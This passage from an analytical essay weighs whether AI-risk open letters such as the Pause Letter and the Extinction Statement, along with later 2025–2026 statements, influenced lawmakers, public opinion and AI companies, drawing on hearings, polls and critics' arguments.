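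Campaigners for a halt have a practical reason to support the letter. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need inspectors who could find large clusters of chips and check what companies were using them for. The employees' tools would have to do much the same, whether governments used them to slow AI development or stop it.

The two sides disagree about what should happen while somebody builds these tools. If the tools take three years to build and companies automate AI research in one, the employees would get everything they asked for two years too late. If automation were ten years away, governments could build the tools first at little risk. Brakel wants limits on recursive self-improvement while the verification technology is being developed, and Lifland's group wants to pause research now and use the time to negotiate. The employees' letter makes waiting harder to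 justify, because it reports that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research".

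## Have the letters changed anything?

Some critics think none of the AI letters has achieved anything, even if what it asked for was right. In their view, famous people sign, newspapers report it, and the companies carry on as before. Others think the letters did harm by making people who worry about AI look foolish or extreme.

### "Virtue signaling"

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman made the first complaint in September 2023, almost exactly six months after the Pause Letter. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he accused the letter's writers of "virtue signaling" and of claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. "It hurts the cause," he said. He thought they had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need.

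A few days earlier, at a festival in London, Hoffman had called a blanket pause "anti-humanist" and laughed at the idea that someone could issue a letter "and every human being is going to stop". He wanted AI to develop faster and expected larger models to be safer because they would be more sophisticated, according to *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as 'foolish'* (Prakash, 2023). He compared AI to cars, which people drove before they knew about seat belts and crumple zones. Hoffman had invested early in OpenAI and co-founded Inflection AI, which had raised $1.3 billion that June, so a pause might well have cost him money.

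His charge combines a claim about the signers' motives with a claim about the letters' results. People signal virtue when they say something that carries little risk in order to look good. But Max Tegmark of FLI told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had kept quiet about their anxiety for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers". Both men could be right about different signers, since Elon Musk risked much less by signing than a young researcher did. Motives don't settle whether the letters changed anything, though, because a minister may be persuaded by a vain signer and ignore a sincere one.

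Hoffman's claim about credibility is easier to check. Two months after the Pause Letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Extinction Statement, and in 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. So the Pause Letter did not stop developers from listening to warnings. It may have hurt FLI's standing with them, since none of the chief executives Tegmark invited to sign the Superintelligence Statement did. But several of them had reason enough to refuse, because the statement would have prohibited what they were trying to build.

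### No pause followed

FLI doesn't dispute that the laboratories ignored its main request. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also concludes that the letter did not affect the industry's pace. In May 2023, for instance, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

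OpenAI held off on training GPT-4's successor for about as long as the signers had asked, but not because of the letter. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that same month that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He also said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass, not a "calendar-clock pause", and asked what anyone would do when the six months were up.

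Whether the letter failed depends on what it was for, and many signers never expected a pause. Tegmark told Albergotti that he hadn't expected one either, and that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. That account is convenient, because a letter can't fail if its organisers can choose its purpose six months later. FLI's Anthony Aguirre did something similar when he called the coming British summit the best bet for "slowing down" AI, which Axios described as a subtle reframing of his original goal.

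Earlier evidence supports the more modest aim, however. Nine days after the date on the letter, FLI's staff wrote that they hoped a pause would "channel the political will" for regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the same Senate hearing in May that he had signed "to call attention to how serious the problems were" and had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". So at least some of those involved wanted attention from the start. They also wanted to bring about new laws, which the letter lists, and to make it easier for others to speak. The letter failed to bring about a halt, but it could still have achieved any of these other aims.

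### What officials did with the letters

Tegmark partly credits the letter for the Senate hearings. The transcript of the first one, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), suggests that AI products were another cause. Senator Josh Hawley opened by saying that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not reached the public's attention. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began with a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written.

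The Pause Letter came up near the end, when Hawley asked the witnesses whether its signers were right. Marcus corrected his description of it, saying the signers wanted to stop only systems like GPT-5, not all AI research. He said that he personally would focus on deployment, and that a company should not release a system to 100 million people without outside review. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal warned that the world would not wait and compared a pause to "sticking our head in the sand". Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and Marcus agreed. The letter led senators to discuss its demand, and the two who gave an opinion rejected it. The printed record also includes a memorandum from FLI, one of ten submissions.

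The letter was better received in Brussels. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the European Union's AI Act published a reply. They disagreed with the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with what they took to be its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies build other products on, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to hold a global summit. Fox News reported that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the work on the Act, called the appeal for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the issue needed attention.

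The final AI Act contains such rules, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. No other letter has come as close to visibly affecting a law, but the idea did not originate with this one. The EU's national governments had already put rules for general-purpose AI into their version of the Act in December 2022. The twelve members first cited the sudden spread of powerful AI, which they said had made them "pause and reflect", and only then mentioned the letter. The letter may have made them firmer or quicker, which is about as much influence as Tudorache's word "another" suggests.

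Heads of government preferred the Extinction Statement. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted it in full, then proposed a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Six weeks later, in October, Rishi Sunak (2023) also quoted it in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

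Sunak cited the signatures as a reason for acting, which is better evidence of influence than a quotation alone. In the same speech he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international report on the science. Both now exist, though the institute has been renamed the AI Security Institute. Ian Hogarth, who had signed the Pause Letter, chaired the taskforce that became the institute, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both letters, chairs the report.

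But Sunak had other reasons to act. His government had announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, before the Extinction Statement. On 24 May, six days before its publication, he discussed existential threats and other risks with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, so he heard the warning in person from three of its most important signers. The statement may have helped by giving him a sentence he could repeat in public, which a private meeting does not provide.

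Officials also toned down the warning as they passed it on. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* acknowledges experts who think some of the risks are overstated. The declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not extinction. The signers' alarm led to an institute that tests models, but not to a law in Britain, because Sunak declined to "rush to regulate".

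The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has presented the year after the Pause Letter as both a success and a disappointment. Its *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) celebrates an "unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". In a review published the same month, Aguirre lists the Bletchley summit, the AI Act and President Biden's executive order, but complains that the most powerful systems are still "largely ungoverned" and that companies face almost no liability when somebody misuses their products. Neither text shows that the letter caused the events Aguirre lists.

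Policy proposals that resemble the Pause Letter and came after it were not necessarily prompted by it. For example, FLI's newsletter covered a March 2024 report that recommended banning the training of models above a certain level of computing power. The US State Department had commissioned that report in 2022, months before the letter appeared.

American bills offer little help in tracing the letters' influence. The legislative findings in SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, credit a working group of experts convened by Governor Newsom and mention no open letter. But citations are weak evidence either way, since a bill can omit a letter that influenced it or cite one that didn't. CAIS's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. If the Extinction Statement helped CAIS win that role by making it better known, the statement influenced the bill without being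 mentioned in it.

### Did the letters make it easier to speak?

Tegmark's main goal is the hardest to test, because people who no longer feel afraid to speak rarely explain why. The order of events fits his account. Two months after the Pause Letter, people who had not signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the three company heads, signed the Extinction Statement.

The Pause Letter was probably not what allowed Hinton and Altman to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Hinton did not sign it because he still worked at Google and did not want to criticise the company before leaving. He said he had changed his mind about the danger because AI was improving faster than he had expected. Altman told an interviewer shortly before the letter came out that his company was "a little bit scared" of its technology. The letter may have mattered more to less prominent people, who had more reason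 to fear ridicule, but nobody has recorded why they spoke out.

### Why the timing proves so little

Public concern about AI did rise in 2023. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In December 2022, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited, and by the following August 52 per cent were. A defender of the letters could point out that both appeared between the two surveys, but so did much else:

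| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 12–18 December 2022 | Pew survey: 38 per cent more concerned than excited |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March 2023 | Newspapers report on the Pause Letter |
| 31 March 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator has ChatGPT blocked |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies in the Senate |
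| 30 May 2023 | CAIS publishes the Extinction Statement |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | Pew survey: 52 per cent more concerned than excited |

The 14-point rise reflects all these events together, as well as millions of people trying ChatGPT for themselves. The letters' effect on press coverage is also hard to isolate. Warning language in the news became up to three times as common after ChatGPT's release, but that period includes both letters.

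Defenders of the letters often cite a single poll, which cannot show a change. In September 2023 Tegmark said opinion polls had "really changed after the letter", since two thirds of Americans now wanted some kind of pause. But YouGov had found 69 per cent in favour of a six-month pause on 3 April, five days after the letter reached the press. Either the letter persuaded most of the country within a week, or many people already held that view or readily adopted it when a pollster asked. Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute likewise reported that 80 per cent of Americans didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, but gave no earlier figure for comparison.

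Daily polling would help isolate a letter's effect on public opinion. But if a pollster questions 1,000 people the day before a letter and another 1,000 the day after, chance alone can make the two results differ by about 4.4 percentage points, which would hide a two-point shift. Polling 1,000 people a day for a week before and a week after would reduce that margin to about 1.7 points, so a two-point shift would be just large enough to detect. Even then, Italy's ban came two days after the Pause Letter made the news, which would make it hard to separate the letter's effect from the ban's.

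Random assignment is better because it separates a letter's effect from the effects of other events. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi used it on a small scale, and their headlines about extinction changed beliefs. Estimating a national effect would also require knowing how many people noticed the letters and how long the effect lasted. If a letter made those who heard of it 8 percentage points more likely to be concerned, and a quarter of the country heard of it, concern would rise by 2 points nationally, a seventh of the increase that Pew measured.

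In a study published in 2017, the political scientists Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White tested the effect of news coverage by persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks. Over the week, the stories added Twitter posts equal to about 63 per cent of a normal day's discussion of the subject. Organisers of open letters could use the same method by choosing the launch week at random. One letter would give only one observation, so they would need to repeat the experiment many times, perhaps with smaller letters to regional papers. To study the effect on legislators, they could brief a random half of a state's lawmakers on a letter and compare how many bills each half went on to sponsor.

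Nobody did anything like this in 2023. The documents support little more than the claim that the letters gave some officials a reason, and something to quote, for doing what they were already inclined to do.

### Mowshowitz changes his mind

Zvi Mowshowitz fears AI himself, but he regrets welcoming the Pause Letter. "This was a mistake. I was wrong," he wrote in October 2025. He thinks the letter weakened the Extinction Statement, which he did sign and considers far better. He also thinks opponents have since used the Pause Letter "as a club" against anyone who warns about advanced AI, whether or not they wanted a pause.

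His first charge does not fit the events of 2023 very well. The most powerful people in the industry signed the Extinction Statement only two months after the Pause Letter. Von der Leyen and Sunak both quoted the statement, whereas the officials who discussed the Pause Letter distanced themselves from it. The more drastic letter may even have helped the milder one by making it look reasonable, which sociologists call a radical flank effect, but experimental evidence suggests that a letter demanding a pause would neither help nor hurt its milder successor very much. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical faction can increase support for a moderate one through radical tactics, such as damaging property, but not through a radical agenda.

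The second charge is better supported. The Superintelligence Statement called for a narrow prohibition, but Sriram Krishnan labelled it "Stop AI", as if it called for a general halt. Opponents of the Pacing the Frontier letter did much the same.

It is less clear that critics needed the Pause Letter to mock warnings about AI, since the "alarmists" won their Luddite Award in January 2016, when the only general letter about AI called for more research. The Pause Letter gave critics a better quotation, and its demand was so definite that it is easy to attribute to anyone with similar worries.

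Mowshowitz also thinks many people have become "much worse" on AI risk since 2023, and suggests asking those who signed the Extinction Statement to reaffirm it. This would be an easy and useful check, but the organisers would also have to ask anyone who refused for their reasons, since they might have changed their mind about the danger or merely found the statement politically awkward.

### Crying wolf and choosing sides

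A commenter on Mowshowitz's post expected the public to ignore the Superintelligence Statement. The commenter thought people were exhausted after twenty years of hearing that everything is an existential crisis, and that more warnings would fall "on deaf ears" until AI caused a real catastrophe.

False alarms can do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of America where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But a tornado warning covers a particular place and hour, so everyone can see whether the tornado came. None of the AI letters gives a date for a catastrophe. The signers of the Pause Letter asked for six months of caution and did not predict disaster when the six months ended. Individual signers run more of a risk of raising a false alarm when they repeat forecasts. In 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti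 that the latest prediction for human-level AI was 2026, with superintelligence expected within a year of that.

Concern about AI hasn't fallen, as it probably would have if people were tiring of the warnings. Pew's measure of public concern was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, and in 2026 almost two thirds of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. More than twice as many people signed the Superintelligence Statement as the Pause Letter. These figures count against a large crying-wolf effect, though they can't rule out a small one. AI also became much more capable over these years, which may have worried people enough to hide any fatigue.

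The Pause Letter has faced the charge of polarisation from the start. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported the day after the letter made news that it was dividing the technology industry, separating AI's critics from one another as well as enthusiasts from sceptics. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues confirmed this within a day. But they had already disagreed with people who fear superintelligence before the letter appeared, so it may have publicised the division more than created it.

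Mowshowitz discusses a different worry, which he credits to Dean Ball, called "negative polarization", in which people oppose a cause because they dislike its supporters. He accepts that this happens, but he accuses some opponents of encouraging it on purpose and then telling safety advocates that their bluntness is to blame. He does not think the advocates should keep quiet as a result.

The American public has not split along party lines over AI. In 2025 Pew found that half of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. The Senate hearing was friendly across party lines, and the signers of the Superintelligence Statement include both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. People who work on AI or invest in it are more sharply divided. Judging by their spending, their biggest fights are over state laws and candidates for Congress, not open letters.

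### The later letters

No government has adopted the prohibition that the 2025 Superintelligence Statement calls for. The best-known official response was Krishnan's dismissal of it. Seven weeks after the statement came out, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. Nobody blames the statement for the order, and rightly so, since the administration had wanted to curb such laws for months. It would be equally wrong to credit the 2023 letters with every summit that followed them just because the letters came first.

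The Pacing the Frontier letter was received more warmly. A congressman endorsed it within days, and in September the lawmakers behind three state laws demanded a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Amodei called his essays on slowing down *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The shared wording is better evidence of influence than the timing, because people can easily develop the same worry independently but are less likely to choose the same unusual phrase. However, Amodei had signed the letter and may have helped spread the phrase before it appeared there.

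On 28 September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they asked for ways to slow or pause such automation, much as the employees had in July. They also asked for independent evaluators and mandatory incident reports. They thought an explosion was far from certain because a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it.

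The paper may not be an effect of the July letter. Pachocki and Dawn Song, who both helped write the paper, had also signed the letter, so the same worry may have produced both texts. The paper also adds evidence that the letter lacked, which could alarm even readers who had never heard of the letter. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper cites figures from Anthropic on the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

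Incidents have changed companies' behavior more visibly than letters have. Stan reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after the attack on Hugging Face. This is closer to what the Pause Letter's signers wanted than anything that happened in 2023. The world leaders who called for control of AI in September 2026 also gave recent incidents as their reason. The employees' letter came out the same month as the attack, so it may have helped officials decide what to ask for once they were alarmed. In September 2023 Aguirre said that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now", and the employees asked for something very similar three years later. FLI may have persuaded them, or they may have seen the same gap from inside the companies.

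The MisAnthropic Statement had the most immediate test, because it came out the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The sale went ahead, but that doesn't show that investors ignored the statement. A company usually sets its offer price the evening before trading begins, after its banks have spent days or weeks collecting orders, so an accusation published that day comes too late to change many minds. There was also no earlier public share price to compare with the price after the statement. An investigator could compare the final offer price with the range the banks were discussing a week earlier, and then compare that difference with the movement of other AI companies' shares over the same days.

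Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic, which CAIS had accused of racing, had delayed its next large training run. The timing does not show that the statement caused the delay, because Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, two months before the statement appeared, and the delay had begun in November as part of that plan. To show that the statement made a difference, CAIS would need evidence that Anthropic changed the plan after 18 November, for instance by lengthening the delay.
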